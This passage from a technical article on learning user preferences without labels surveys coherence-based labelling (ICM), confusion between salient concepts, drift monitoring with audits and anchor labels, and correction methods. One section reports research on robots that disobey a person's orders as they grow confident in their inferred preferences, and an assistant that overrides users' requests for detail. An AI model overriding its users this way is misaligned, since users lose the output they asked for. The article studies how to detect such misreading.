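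4. Keep the change if it raises the score. If it lowers the score by d, keep it anyway with probability exp(−d/T).
5. Lower T slightly and go back to step 2.

The last two steps come from *simulated annealing*, a search method named after the slow cooling of metal. T is the temperature, which at step n is 10/(1 + 0.99 log n), with a minimum of 0.01. The search accepts a loss of 5 points 61% of the time at the first step but only 2% of the time at step 1,000. Unlike EM, ICM can therefore pass through a worse set of labels to reach a better one, and it can revisit an early label that seems inconsistent with later ones.

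Cooling too fast removes this advantage. Qiu and colleagues warn that a search like theirs then settles on a narrow set of answers before it has explored enough. In early runs on school mathematics problems, their search sometimes collapsed, which they think happened because it favoured coherent but inaccurate answers. Collapse became less common when they drew half of the new answers from the model's initial state. Drawing on the initial state helps if that state was good, but it would also preserve an initial misreading. Even with this remedy and the best setting, accuracy rose from 25% to an average peak of 46% and then fell to 36% by the final round, and a learner without an answer key wouldn't have known when to stop.

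ICM starts with eight labelled examples, or seeds, as a compromise between labelling none and labelling all. With no seeds, the model lacked the context to understand the task and did little better than guessing. Labelling every example at the start, whether at random or with the model's unaided guesses, often trapped the search, which Wen and colleagues attribute to noise. If 2,000 labels are already in place, each correction has to be consistent with 1,999 others, many of them wrong. With eight seeds, later labels soon outnumber the seeds, even if all eight are wrong. When Wen and colleagues made all eight seed labels wrong on a test of common misconceptions, the final accuracy fell only moderately.

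This robustness also means that the search may override eight correct seeds as readily as eight wrong ones. If the seeds come from a user whose wishes the pretrained model would be unlikely to predict, the designers should stop the search from changing them.

### What ICM achieved

When judging helpfulness and harmlessness, Llama 3.1 70B (an open-weight model from 2024) agreed with the majority of four human raters on 68.0% of pairs after training on ICM's labels, and on 65.5% after training on labels from one human annotator per pair. When judging mathematics solutions and common misconceptions, training on ICM's labels came within about a point of training on the correct answers.

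Wen and colleagues also used ICM to train a chat assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. They had the pretrained model label 5,000 pairs of responses, trained a reward model on those labels, and then trained the assistant against the reward model for 250,000 episodes. The assistant scored about the same on average as one trained in the same way on production-grade human labels. It scored higher on chat and safety and lower on mathematics and code. Another reward model produced these scores, so they are indirect evidence of what people would prefer. In tests of the Claude 4 Sonnet reward models themselves, the one trained on 5,000 human labels was more accurate on average than the one trained on ICM's labels.

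This assistant required a version of ICM that could handle long examples. This version starts with the model's own labels for all the data, then repeatedly trains on part of the data and relabels the rest. The original search had often got stuck when it started from a full set of the model's own guesses. A likely reason this starting point worked here is that Claude 4 Sonnet's first guesses were already good.

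ICM fails when the intended concept isn't salient to the model. Wen and colleagues imagined someone who likes poems about the sun, and made pairs of poems in which only one contains the word "sun". They told the model only to judge which poem was better, and it did no better than chance. Personal assistants have to learn private tastes like this one.

ICM also finds some shared moral concepts more readily than others. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei) tested it on several kinds of moral judgment. With Llama 3.1 8B, ICM raised accuracy from 65% to 86% on everyday morality, but only from 52% to 60% on utilitarian comparisons, such as which of two experiences is more pleasant.

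It isn't clear how much of ICM's success comes from the search for coherence. In *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues found that on the helpfulness task, a model shown one example with a random label performed within a percentage point of a model shown correctly labelled examples. The example seems to help the model understand the task, whatever its label. When they ran ICM's published code on the same data, the accuracy of its labels rose to about 75%, then fell to about 46% before it had labelled all 256 examples. They had confirmed their settings with Wen's team, and other researchers told them they had had similar problems.

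Two commenters on *Unsupervised elicitation of language models*, a post presenting ICM, raise related doubts. One, who mentored follow-up projects, became more sceptical that mutual predictability matters much. The other, who had been replicating the method, gave more credit to the checks for contradictions and the wording of the claims. When that commenter tried ICM on a set of everyday moral dilemmas, it grouped restraint with self-care and assertiveness with duty, a coherent division but not necessarily the one a designer would want.

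### When another concept stands out more

Standard tests may overstate how well such methods work, because the intended concept is often the most obvious pattern in the data. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, built tests in which it isn't. They used bootstrapped few-shot prompting, in which the model's labels from one round serve as examples for the next, as a substitute for ICM that takes less compute. They also tested *probes*, simple classifiers that read an answer from the model's internal activity.

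In one test, Llama 3.1 8B had to choose between a correct and an incorrect solution to a school mathematics problem. Canavan and colleagues then gave one of the two solutions, chosen at random, an irrelevant feature:

- When the prompt mentioned that a professor agreed with one solution, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy.
- When one solution had extra punctuation, most stayed within 5 points of their original accuracy.
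- When one solution was in a different tense, most stayed within 2 points.

The researchers think unsupervised methods are more likely to pick out the professor's opinion because it is the most salient of these features to the model.

Another test used political statements with separate labels for factual correctness and political leaning. The prompt asked whether each statement was correct, but for all the methods that lacked labels for this task, except one type of ensemble, the answers matched political leaning better than correctness. In a test on comments from news sites, the prompt asked whether each comment was sexually explicit, but most methods' answers matched toxicity at least as well as explicitness. Similarly, an assistant told to look for "satisfied" remarks could pick out "polite" ones instead.

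The unsupervised probes also had help that a real learner wouldn't get. A probe can separate true statements from false ones without determining which group is which, so Canavan and colleagues chose whichever direction scored better against the correct answers. Without those answers, a learner would face the same problem as EM with raters, where the opposite labels fit equally well.

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested for overconfidence by mixing mathematics solutions with political opinions that have no objectively correct answer. Ideally, the model would give very high or low scores to the mathematics and intermediate scores to the opinions. They measured how much of the total variation in scores came from variation among the mathematics solutions. This would be 50% if the model treated both kinds of claim alike, and close to 100% if it scored them as intended. With Llama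 3.1 70B, every method that lacked labels for the task stayed below 60%. Their summary of the work, *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, reports that bootstrapped prompting marked all the politically liberal answers as correct. A value learner that did this would treat one side of a disagreement as fact and have no reason to ask the user what she thinks.

Two remedies helped in some cases, but no method did well reliably. One remedy combines 128 or 256 probes into an ensemble, in the hope that some track the intended concept. The other adds training on an easy task with known answers, such as which of two numbers is larger. Ensembles built from the main patterns of variation in the model's activity avoided the confusion with political leaning but not the confusion with toxicity.

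### Coherent labels for different groups

A search for one coherent set of values will misrepresent people who disagree with one another. Mahbub, Pei and Feng (2026), in *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment*, therefore run ICM separately for each group. The model labels claims such as "most people from Brazil would answer this question 'should'". The researchers run each search from several random starts and keep the highest-scoring labels. A chat model then uses the labelled claims as examples to predict the group's other answers.

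The table compares ICM's labels with correct labels. For the surveys, the correct labels are each group's most common answers. The first three rows show the percentage of correct predictions, and the last row shows an AI judge's rating out of 5.

| Test, with Llama 3.1 70B | ICM labels | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|
| Opinions in 13 countries | 71.7 | 71.2 |
| Opinions of US political groups | 81.9 | 81.0 |
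| Preferred style of chat answer | 78.7 | 79.2 |
| Written answers for US political groups | 4.29 | 4.44 |

Without examples, the chat model scored 63.9% on the first test and 69.5% on the second. To find out whether coherence mattered, Mahbub and colleagues also made sets of labels that were as accurate as ICM's but less coherent. These labels did worse on all four tests. Mahbub and colleagues report a gap of about eight points on the two surveys, though their detailed results for the 13 countries show a gap of less than five. Coherent examples apparently make it easier for a model to extend a pattern to new questions, which would also apply to a coherent misreading.

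ICM failed in some cases that the averages don't show. It didn't significantly improve predictions for Nigeria or Russia, and it made predictions for Brazil worse. On three of the four tests, the smallest model, OLMo-3-7B, did worse with ICM's examples than with no examples. The survey tests also reward the most common answer in each group, so a high score doesn't mean the model understands a member who disagrees with the majority.

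For each of the three countries with the lowest accuracy, Mahbub and colleagues supplied correct answers to the four survey questions where ICM was least certain, and kept those answers fixed during the search. Accuracy for Nigeria rose by about 33 points, to 70%, compared with only 42% when the questions were chosen at random. Some of this gain may be luck, because they used a single random seed and had picked the countries for their poor results. But the coherence score fell as accuracy rose, so the higher-scoring labels described Nigerian opinion less accurately.

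### Starting from rough rationality

A learner that watches what people do needs a starting assumption about how well they pursue their goals. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tested whether a learner could work out people's biases and goals together. They simulated 12 kinds of people moving around small grid worlds with good and bad squares. Some were short-sighted, some gave in to nearby temptations, and some misjudged risks. Half of the 12 also chose partly at random. A neural network learned how these people planned, while the learner estimated how much they valued each square.

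Shah and colleagues then measured how much of the available reward an agent would obtain by acting on the inferred values:

| Starting point | Share of available reward |
|---|---|
| Known values for most of the tasks | 89.5% |
| Planner first trained to imitate a rational person, then adjusted | 86.4% |
| Planner fixed as noisily rational | 79.7% |
| Planner fixed as perfectly rational | 67.0% |
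| No starting assumption | 2.6% |

With no starting assumption, the learner learned almost nothing about what people want, as expected from Armstrong and Mindermann's proof. Yet Shah and colleagues found that in new grids it predicted 72% of a perfectly rational person's moves, compared with 64% for the version that started from rationality. A designer who chose between them by predictive accuracy would therefore have picked the version that was worse at learning what people want.

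Starting from known values worked well, but 7,000 of the 8,000 demonstrations came with those values, far more than a few seeds. Starting from the assumption that people are rational worked because the simulated people were fairly good at getting what they wanted. The neural network also introduced errors. An exact planner recovered 98% of the reward from a perfectly rational person, but only 9% from one who chose noisily.

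A learner should start by assuming that people are rational but be able to revise that assumption, because people's mistakes can reveal what they value. *Human irrationality* (2021) describes a rational person who walks away from a hole whatever the rewards beyond it are worth, so their choice doesn't show which reward they prefer. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the reward they value more. A learner that accounts for the optimism can infer this preference, but one that always assumes rationality may misread the choice.

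### Picking seeds and comparing restarts

Before collecting seeds, the designers should list the concepts the model might mistake for the intended one, such as politeness for satisfaction. They should then ask people to label examples where only one of the two concepts applies, including polite complaints and rude compliments.

Suppose the assistant is 99% sure that the label it must predict means "polite" when it really means "satisfied", and that each human label is independently right 90% of the time. A polite remark from a satisfied user doesn't change the odds, because both concepts predict the same label. A polite complaint that a person labels "dissatisfied" multiplies the odds in favour of the right concept by 9. Three such complaints raise that concept's probability from 1% to 88%. If only one remark in 20 separates the two concepts, the designers would need about 60 randomly chosen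 remarks to get three useful ones. They should also lock these seeds, as Mahbub and colleagues did, so that the search can't overwrite them.

Rarer readings take more restarts to detect. If a fraction p of random starts leads to a certain reading, then R restarts all miss it with probability (1 − p)^R. Ten restarts have a 95% chance of finding any reading that at least 26% of starts lead to, and thirty will usually find one that 10% lead to. Ten to thirty is reasonable for a method that needs little compute, such as bootstrapped prompting. It may be too many for ICM, since Shrivastava and colleagues needed hours on four high-end processors to label 256 examples once. Going far beyond thirty is rarely worthwhile, because a reading that only one start in a thousand leads to would take about 3,000 restarts to find, and trying a few well-chosen seeds would take less compute.

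Restarts should differ in more than their random labels. If they all use the same pretrained model and the same wording, they can agree because they share a misconception. Thirty runs on the sun poems might all settle on the same conventional idea of a good poem. It helps to reword the claim, try another pretrained model, and start some runs from seeds that favour the opposite reading.

The designers can then compare the runs in pairs. If two runs agree on nearly everything, they have reached the same reading, though it may be the wrong one. If they disagree on nearly everything, they have probably learned the same division with the labels swapped, and a few reliable human labels can show which version is right. If they agree on about half of a balanced set, they have probably learned unrelated concepts. If they differ only on certain remarks, those are the ones to ask people about.

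A run's score measures how well its labels fit the model's expectations. The score is useful for discarding runs that got stuck in a poor local maximum, but we still need this comparison to choose among the rest, because we can only check whether the labels also fit the user with human labels that the search hasn't used.

The highest-scoring reading can even be one to which the model gives a low probability. In an example from Qiu and colleagues, there is a 30% chance that someone has mayonnaise on both burgers and fries, and a 17.5% chance of each of four combinations without mayonnaise. A search for the most coherent answer would choose mayonnaise on both because it is the most likely single combination, although it has a 70% chance of being wrong about both foods. A learner that kept all five possibilities would have good reason to ask whether the person likes mayonnaise.

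## Detecting drift

Comparing restarts can show that a reading depends on the starting point, but not how that reading changes over months of use. Suppose the brief-or-detailed assistant began with a good idea of what its users want and has trained on its own readings ever since. Its designers need to notice if that idea drifts away from what users want, but most of the obvious metrics from the training loop can improve while the readings get worse.

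### Signs that mislead

Designers can learn very little from rising confidence, since the crude assistant grew confident from remarks that contained no information. A better fit doesn't prove that the learner is right either, because EM's likelihood can rise as EM converges on the wrong groups, and ICM's coherence score can be higher for less accurate labels. Agreement among the learner's own samples can also mislead, as in the run where agreement approached 100% while accuracy fell to zero.

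*Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) explains why agreement fails in this way. A parameter that pushes every answer in the same direction, for example towards a favourite number, is rewarded on all the training problems at once, while one that affects a single problem is rewarded only on that problem. Training on agreement therefore favours the shared push, whether or not it is relevant to the task. When the push towards a favourite answer was removed in a neural network, another shared pattern took over and accuracy still fell. A monitor that checks only for identical answers would miss this second kind of collapse. Taking more samples doesn't help either. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026), using 16 or more samples per question made training collapse sooner under several kinds of self-generated reward.

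The designers could ask the model which of its beliefs about a user are guesses. In *The Personalization Mirage*, Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026) gave 12 models three facts about each of 150 invented people and had them write things such as a gift suggestion or a description of the person's home. An independent AI judge found that, depending on the model, the facts didn't support 35% to 49% of the claims about the person. The models then audited their own answers. Qwen3-8B flagged the fewest claims as unsupported (13%), but the judge found the most in its answers (49%). Models that reported fewer problems tended to have more, though with only 12 models this could be chance. Self-audits were more useful for comparing answers from the same model, and usually helped to pick out the worse ones. A designer can use them to decide which notes to check first, but not to conclude that the notes are sound.

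### Revisions that the learner could have predicted

The cheapest useful test needs only the learner's logs. A sound Bayesian can't predict the direction of its own next revision. If the assistant expected tomorrow's evidence to raise its belief from 60% to 70%, it should already believe 70%. In symbols,

average of (next belief − current belief), given the current belief = 0

A quantity whose expected next value equals its current value is a *martingale*. For example, an assistant that is 60% sure of "brief" and uses β = 1 expects the user to pick the short version with probability 0.546. Its belief will rise to 0.803 if she does and fall to 0.356 if she doesn't, and the average of these, weighted by their probabilities, is exactly 0.60.

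He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, turn this into a test. They record many beliefs before and after an update and fit a straight line:

revision = M × current belief + constant

The slope M is the Martingale Score. A positive M means high beliefs tend to rise and low ones tend to fall, which is the observable pattern of entrenchment.

Suppose four users all say "thanks, that's enough", and the remark carries no information. The crude assistant revises its beliefs as follows:

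| Belief in "brief" before | After | Revision |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.08 | −0.12 |
| 0.40 | 0.20 | −0.20 |
| 0.60 | 0.80 | +0.20 |
| 0.80 | 0.92 | +0.12 |

The fitted slope is 0.55. A learner that ignored the remark, as it should, would have a slope of 0.

He and colleagues measured the slope in six language models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1. The models either reasoned step by step or debated a copy of themselves about three kinds of question: forecasts of real events, opinions from r/ChangeMyView, and whether a conference would accept a paper given its reviews. GPT-4o rated the belief expressed in each step. With step-by-step reasoning, the slope was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, prompt and type of question. It averaged 0.04 for forecasts, 0.09 for paper decisions and 0.10 for opinions. At 0.10, a model that starts at 80% revises its belief upwards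 by five points more per step than one that starts at 30%, and this can add up over many steps. A prompt that encouraged critical thinking barely lowered the average.

On forecasts, setups with slopes further from zero were also less accurate. Setups with a slope of about 0.04 did worse than always answering 50%. He and colleagues couldn't show the same link for paper decisions, which they attribute to noise in the decisions. They studied only how models reason, not how models respond to new evidence from outside, so a value learner that updates on users' remarks needs its own measurement.

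A positive slope doesn't prove misreading, because it also appears when the assistant starts out underconfident. Suppose the assistant is 60% sure of each user's likelier preference but is right for 80% of users. Updating on one correctly read choice from each user will then give a slope of 0.41. Initial overconfidence lowers the slope and can hide real misreading. When the slope is positive, the designers should therefore test the assistant with a few remarks whose meaning they know. Uninformative remarks should leave its belief unchanged, and a plain request for detail should never raise its confidence that the user prefers brief answers.

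The test also misses a learner that is already nearly certain. At beliefs of 1% and 99%, the crude assistant can hardly update, and its slope falls to 0.013. If the assistant reads every remark as evidence that the person wants brevity, regardless of what it believed before, the error appears in the constant, not the slope. Designers should therefore check both the slope and the constant, starting before the assistant becomes nearly certain.

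### Behaviour that no hypothesis explains

The slope describes how a learner moves between the hypotheses it has, so it doesn't directly show whether all of them are false. To find that out, the learner has to check how well its best hypothesis fits.

Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, built this check into a robot arm that carries a cup to a table. The robot considered three things a person might care about: efficient movement, keeping the cup near the table, and keeping it away from a laptop. It used the exponential choice model, but it estimated β together with the person's priorities. If some set of priorities explains what the person does, β is high for that set. If none does, β is low for every set, because the person looks random whatever the robot assumes they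 want. The robot raises a flag when

for every set of priorities, the most probable β is below a chosen threshold

This keeps the learner from settling on "brief" first and then attributing the user's contrary choices to carelessness. We can learn little about the model from a low β under one preference if another preference explains the same choices well.

Twelve people guided the robot arm by hand. When they steered the cup away from the laptop, the robot had high confidence in the correct priority in 10 of the 12 demonstrations. Its confidence was low for every set of priorities when they steered the cup away from their own bodies, which its model did not include.

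The robot needs a faster method when someone pushes it in the middle of a task. It compares the push with the smallest one that would have had the same effect on the things it knows about:

estimated β = k / (2λ × (squared force of the push − squared force of the smallest equivalent push))

Here k is the number of dimensions of the push, and λ is how much people mind effort. Someone who wants the cup lower pushes straight down, which is efficient and gives a high β. Someone tilting the cup upright may also lower it a little, but inefficiently, so β is low. The robot then scales its update by the probability that its model explains the push, so it learns nothing from the push if that probability is 0.

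In a second study, 12 people corrected the arm during four tasks. When the robot's model lacked the feature they were correcting, the robot that estimated β ended significantly closer to the desired behaviour than one that took every push at face value. When the model included the feature, the two did not differ significantly.

Bobu and colleagues also found a case that the check misses. From a different starting position, some demonstrations that kept the cup away from the person's body also kept it away from the laptop, and the robot became confident that the person cared about the laptop. Our assistant could make the same mistake. Suppose a user always picks the answer that cites sources, which the assistant's model ignores. If half of the sourced answers are short, her choices look random whether the assistant assumes she wants brief or detailed answers, and it can raise a flag. If 80%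 of them are long, she looks like someone who wants detail and chooses correctly 80% of the time. The designers would need to offer her short answers with sources to tell whether she cares about length or sources.

A low β can also mean that the task is awkward. When people had to keep the cup close to the table, most lowered it gradually instead of at once, and the robot needed several demonstrations to recognise what they wanted. When β is low, Bobu and colleagues suggest that the robot may either ask for clarification or dismiss the correction and carry on. Dismissing it keeps the robot from learning the wrong lesson, but a value learner that dismisses everything it can't explain will never learn what its model is missing. It should at least count these corrections and report the total.

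### Disagreement that starts too soon

A learner that sometimes overrides its user should do so at a predictable rate. In *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017), a robot receives orders from a person who sometimes makes mistakes. It infers the person's preferences from the orders and takes whichever action looks best. With a correct model, the robot obeys nearly every order at first, because it has little other information about the person. As it learns, it obeys less, until it follows an order only when the ordered action is the best one. In the long run, its rate of disobedience should match the person's rate of mistakes.

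If a robot's model lacks something the person cares about, the robot disobeys more than it should. In simulations with ten features, a robot whose model lacked some of them could do worse than one that blindly obeyed. Adding irrelevant features to the model made the robot more obedient and did no lasting harm.

Milli and colleagues use the start of this curve as a test. Their robot picks the preferences that make the orders so far most probable. After a single order, some set of preferences will normally make that order the best choice, so the robot should agree with it. The procedure is:

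1. Obey the first ten orders whatever the estimate.
2. For each order, estimate the person's preferences from that order alone, and check whether the robot would have chosen the same action.
3. If the share of matches is well below 100%, assume that the model lacks a feature and keep obeying.

In simulation, this robot did better than the original when features were missing and equally well when they weren't.

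For example, suppose the assistant offers short, medium and long versions of each answer, and its model allows only "shorter is better" and "longer is better". Neither preference makes the medium version best. If a user picks it in four of her first ten choices, the match rate is 60%, and the designers know that the model needs something more, such as an ideal length. With only a short and a long version, one of the two preferences would explain any choice she made. The match rate would then be 100% however bad the model was, so the test needs to include options that a wrong model can't explain.

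The expected rate of obedience to first orders also depends on how the robot forms its estimate. A robot that averages over its beliefs may reasonably reject a first order that conflicts with a strong prior, so the expected rate is no longer close to 100%.

Designers can learn from the other end of the curve even without the formal test. If an established assistant gives short answers to 40% of requests for detail, it is acting as though the users making those requests are wrong about what they want 40% of the time, and the designers can ask whether they believe users are wrong that often.

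### Audits by people

None of these tests compares the learner's readings with what people meant. The history of *semantic drift* shows why that comparison is needed. In the 2000s, researchers built systems that extended their own word lists. Given a few women's first names, a system would search text for phrases that occur around those names, use the phrases to find more names, and repeat. Once it picked up "Rose" and "Iris", it could learn phrases about flowers and start adding tulips. Curran, Murphy and Scholz called this semantic drift in 2007. They proposed growing several lists at once and treating them as mutually exclusive, so that a list of flowers limits how far a list of names can drift. Murphy and Curran then tested this remedy on new tasks in *Experiments in Mutual Exclusion Bootstrapping*.

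The Never-Ending Language Learner (NELL) applied the same idea on a much larger scale. In *Toward an Architecture for Never-Ending Language Learning*, Carlson, Betteridge and colleagues (2010) gave it 123 categories, such as cities and birds, and 55 relations, such as which team plays which sport, with 10 to 15 examples of each. NELL read web pages, accepted the facts it found most credible, retrained on them and read again, in a loop that Carlson and colleagues compare to EM. As safeguards, four components looked for facts in different ways, a less certain fact needed support from more than one of them, and nothing could belong to two incompatible categories.

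In 67 days, NELL accepted 242,453 beliefs. Its output looked healthy throughout, with a few thousand new beliefs in every round. Carlson and colleagues then had people check 100 randomly chosen beliefs from each third of the run:

| Rounds | Beliefs accepted | Correct in the sample | Implied number of wrong beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–22 | 88,502 | 90% | about 9,000 |
| 23–44 | 77,835 | 71% | about 23,000 |
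| 45–66 | 76,116 | 57% | about 33,000 |

This version of NELL never withdrew a belief, so every mistake stayed in the training data for later rounds. Carlson and colleagues planned to have a person correct it for 10 to 15 minutes a day, but in this run people did little more than approve its inference rules every ten rounds. Later versions removed old beliefs that seemed wrong and let people give feedback through a public website.

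The designers of our assistant can audit it in the same way. They draw remarks at random from everything users wrote, including remarks that the learner discarded, and get anchor labels from people who can't see the learner's reading. Ideally, these are the users who wrote the remarks. Suppose that the learner agreed with people on 90% of remarks at launch, and the designers want to know if agreement has fallen to 80%. They accept a 5% chance of a false alarm and want a 90% chance of catching a real fall. The number of labels they need is approximately

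n = [(1.645 × √(0.9 × 0.1) + 1.282 × √(0.8 × 0.2)) / (0.9 − 0.8)]² = 101

The square roots measure how much a single label varies at each level of agreement. Chance alone pushes a result more than 1.645 standard deviations in a given direction 5% of the time, and more than 1.282 standard deviations 10% of the time. The designers could collect 100 labels and raise the alarm at 16 or more disagreements. An exact calculation gives this rule a 4% chance of a false alarm and an 87% chance of catching the fall. With about 110 labels, the chance of catching the fall rises to 90%.

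Repeated audits need more labels. If the designers run a 5% test every month, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 46%, and with weekly tests it is 93%. A simple correction divides the 5% by the number of tests:

| Audit | Labels needed |
|---|---|
| Once | 101 |
| Every month for a year | 170 per month |
| Every week for a year | 208 per week |
| Once, with ten groups of users tested separately | 165 per group, or 1,650 in all |

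The number of labels needed rises most when the drift affects only a small group. Suppose the assistant comes to misread half of the remarks from a group that writes 5% of all remarks. Overall agreement falls only from 90% to 88%, and detecting that drop would take about 2,070 randomly sampled labels. A dozen labels from the group are enough if four or more disagreements trigger an alarm. But the designers have to know which group to sample, so they should list the groups likely to be misread in advance, such as people who write in a second language.

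An audit still misses any misreading that its labellers share, and any missing warning that users never noticed.

### Drift in AI judges

Many teams have a language model grade every answer so that they need fewer human labels, but this judge can drift too. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) studies what happens when a provider replaces the model behind a judge without notice. A fall in scores could then mean that the product got worse or that the judge got stricter.

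Li uses a fixed set of anchors, which are old items with human scores that never change, and has the current judge keep re-scoring them. Changes in the product can't affect these items, so if the gap between the judge's scores and the human ones moves, the judge must have changed. Li tried this on a real version change that raised most average scores slightly, by at most 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. With 200 anchors and one re-scored for every five new items, the method detected the change in all 60 runs on assistant answers and in 50 of 60 on summaries. With 50 anchors and one re-scored for every 20 new items, it detected the change in only 4 of 60 runs for each type of item.

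Li also tested the common practice of repeating a 5% significance test after every new score. On assistant answers, this raised a false alarm in 75% of runs in which nothing had changed. Li's monitor instead works like a series of fair bets against the claim that nothing has changed. For our audit, the designers could start with a stake of 1, double it at each disagreement and multiply it by 8/9 at each agreement. If agreement is still 90%, the stake doesn't grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, however often the designers check. If agreement has fallen to 80%, the stake will reach 20 after about 75 labels on average. The stake usually shrinks while agreement stays at 90%, which would delay detection of a later change, so the designers should restart it every few months, although each restart carries its own 5% risk of a false alarm.

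Drift that affects only a small group can also go undetected. When Li made the product slightly worse on just one topic, a monitor that pooled all the topics never detected the change, but one that tracked each topic separately did, using the same number of expensive judgments.

The same method helps with a value learner that retrains on its own readings. The designers can keep 200 labelled remarks out of its training data and have each new version read them. If accuracy on the held-out remarks falls, the learner has changed. If that accuracy holds steady while agreement on new remarks falls, the users or how they write have probably changed. The labels go out of date if people's standards change, so Li recommends refreshing these anchor remarks from time to time.

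### Drift in stored profiles

An assistant that keeps notes about its user can drift without retraining. Sun and colleagues ran a small pilot in which 12 models updated a profile over eight rounds of conversation. GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.1 ended with more than 120 inferred attributes each. The five models that added attributes fastest removed at most 5% of their entries from one round to the next, and no model withdrew an inference in response to the user contradicting it. GPT-5.5 kept "urban professional lifestyle" for someone who later described visiting a big city for fun for the first time. The pilot covered only two invented users, and the models had instructions to keep earlier entries, so the totals mean little. But designers can easily track how often new remarks lead the assistant to remove a note, and a rate near zero over months would be suspicious.

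Better search through old conversations won't solve this on its own. In *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (2026), DeepSeek-V4-Flash was given all the relevant passages and still got 36 of 306 questions wrong. Two AI judges agreed that it had relied on out-of-date information in 16 of the 36, though human annotators tend to attribute errors to this cause less often.

Users also change their minds, so a fixed profile can become outdated. *HorizonBench* (2026) tests whether models track these changes, using six months of simulated conversation for each of 360 users. A user mentions a life event, such as a new job, without saying which preference it changed. The old preference is one of the answer choices, so a model that remembers the user's words perfectly can still choose it and fail.

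Designers have to measure two errors together: changing the profile when the user hasn't changed, and leaving it alone when she has. *CAPTURE* (Hossain, Shayoni and Morol, 2026) uses test conversations that include sarcasm, typos and weak hints. A memory that favoured the latest statement wrongly updated the profile in 41% of these cases, against 9% for the paper's own system, which can ask the user when it is unsure. The two accepted similar shares of genuine changes (86% and 84%). Hossain and colleagues designed both the system and the test, so the results probably make the system look better than it is.

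The designers can test what a note does by using Cahyono's method of asking the same question with the same facts and changing only one line of the memory. Any consistent difference between the answers must come from that line. If removing "prefers short, simple answers" brings back a warning about drug interactions, the note is harmful, whether or not the user ever stated that preference.

### A monitoring schedule

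The cheap checks can run all the time, and their results can guide the use of human labels. A reasonable schedule for an assistant with many users is:

| When | What to do | When to look closer |
|---|---|---|
| Before launch | Set aside 200 remarks with human labels, and record how many the learner reads correctly | Accuracy is already low for some group |
| Each user's first ten choices | Check whether each choice, taken alone, fits a preference the learner can represent | Several choices don't |
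| Every week | Compute the slope and constant of the week's revisions, and the share of corrections that no hypothesis explains | The slope or constant is clearly above or below zero, or the share rises |
| Every month | Get labels for 170 random new remarks, and for a dozen from each small group | 29 or more disagreements in the main sample, or 4 in a group |
| After any change of model, prompt or judge | Run the 200 labelled remarks again | Accuracy falls |
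| Every three months | Remove profile notes one at a time and repeat a set of test questions; replace some of the old anchors | An answer gains something the user needed |

With many groups and a dozen labels for each, some false alarms are certain, so when a group triggers an alarm, the designers should collect more labels from it.

An assistant with a single user can't follow the monthly part of this schedule, because nobody will answer 170 questions about what they meant. The user might answer twelve, which is enough to detect an assistant that misreads half of what she writes but would usually miss one that misreads a fifth.

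## Using outside evidence to restore correction

Designers can learn from an audit that their assistant misreads people, but they then have to correct it. They usually have a few hundred human judgments, compared with thousands or millions of the assistant's own readings. If they simply add the judgments to the training data, the assistant's readings will outweigh the judgments.

### What makes evidence an anchor

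The content of an anchor label doesn't depend on the learner's current estimate. The choice of which cases to label shouldn't depend on it either if anchors are to correct the learner. A builder can check both conditions by imagining that the learner had started out believing the opposite, then asking whether the designers would have chosen the same cases and whether people would have given the same answers.

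Only some fresh human judgments pass this test. A user's reply to "You seem to prefer short answers, is that right?" fails because the question shows her the learner's estimate before she answers. A thumbs-up on a short answer also fails, because the assistant had already decided to keep it short. It would be better to pick one of her requests at random and show her a short and a long answer in random order. Such judgments can be hard to replace later. *EuroExec* (2026), which used experts to test language models on executives' decisions, warns that other evaluators would have given different numbers, and that newer models become harder to add as the organisers lose access to the original experts.

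Observed outcomes are another possible source of outside evidence. Whether a user got her router working is a fact regardless of what the assistant believed about her. But an assistant that sends only short answers can't observe what happens after long ones, so it has to send some long ones at random. Someone also has to interpret the outcome. Gorman and Armstrong showed with a simulated recommender that finishing a video doesn't prove the user enjoyed it.

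In *co-training*, two readers with different information label cases for each other, here as "satisfied" or "annoyed". One might read the user's remark while the other sees only what she did next, such as copying the answer or asking for more. If each reader is right 80% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, they will agree on 68% of cases and be right on 94% of those. If they always make the same mistakes, they will agree on every case but be right on only 80%. The second reader is useful only while its mistakes differ from the first's, and each round of training on the other's labels makes the two more alike. Two readers can also agree on every case while both have the labels swapped.

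Logical constraints, such as ICM's rule against contradictions, don't depend on the learner's estimate. But they can't show which of two coherent readings is right, because reversing every preference in a consistent set leaves it consistent.

Another AI model trained on similar text is likely to share some of the learner's misconceptions, even if it has never seen the learner's estimate. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) lists systematic errors of AI judges, including sensitivity to prompt wording and answer order, and notes that many evaluation systems nevertheless treat a judge's output as the truth. Human and AI labels can also become hard to tell apart. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), human experts scored 15 of the 54 sets of code used as "ground truth", and a model calibrated to those experts scored the other 39. The paper acknowledges that its agreement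 figures mostly measure agreement with that model.

Of these candidates, only fresh judgments and outcomes from randomly chosen cases can serve as anchors on their own. Second readers and AI judges are better treated as extra sources of pseudo-labels, whose errors can be measured against the anchors.

### Correcting an average

Suppose the learner classifies 80% of 10,000 users as wanting brief answers. The designers choose 200 of the 10,000 at random and ask them whether they want brief answers. The learner had also classified 80% of these 200 as wanting brief answers, but only 60% say they do.

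If the designers replace the learner's 200 readings with the users' answers and average everything, they get

(9,800 × 80% + 200 × 60%) / 10,000 = 79.6%

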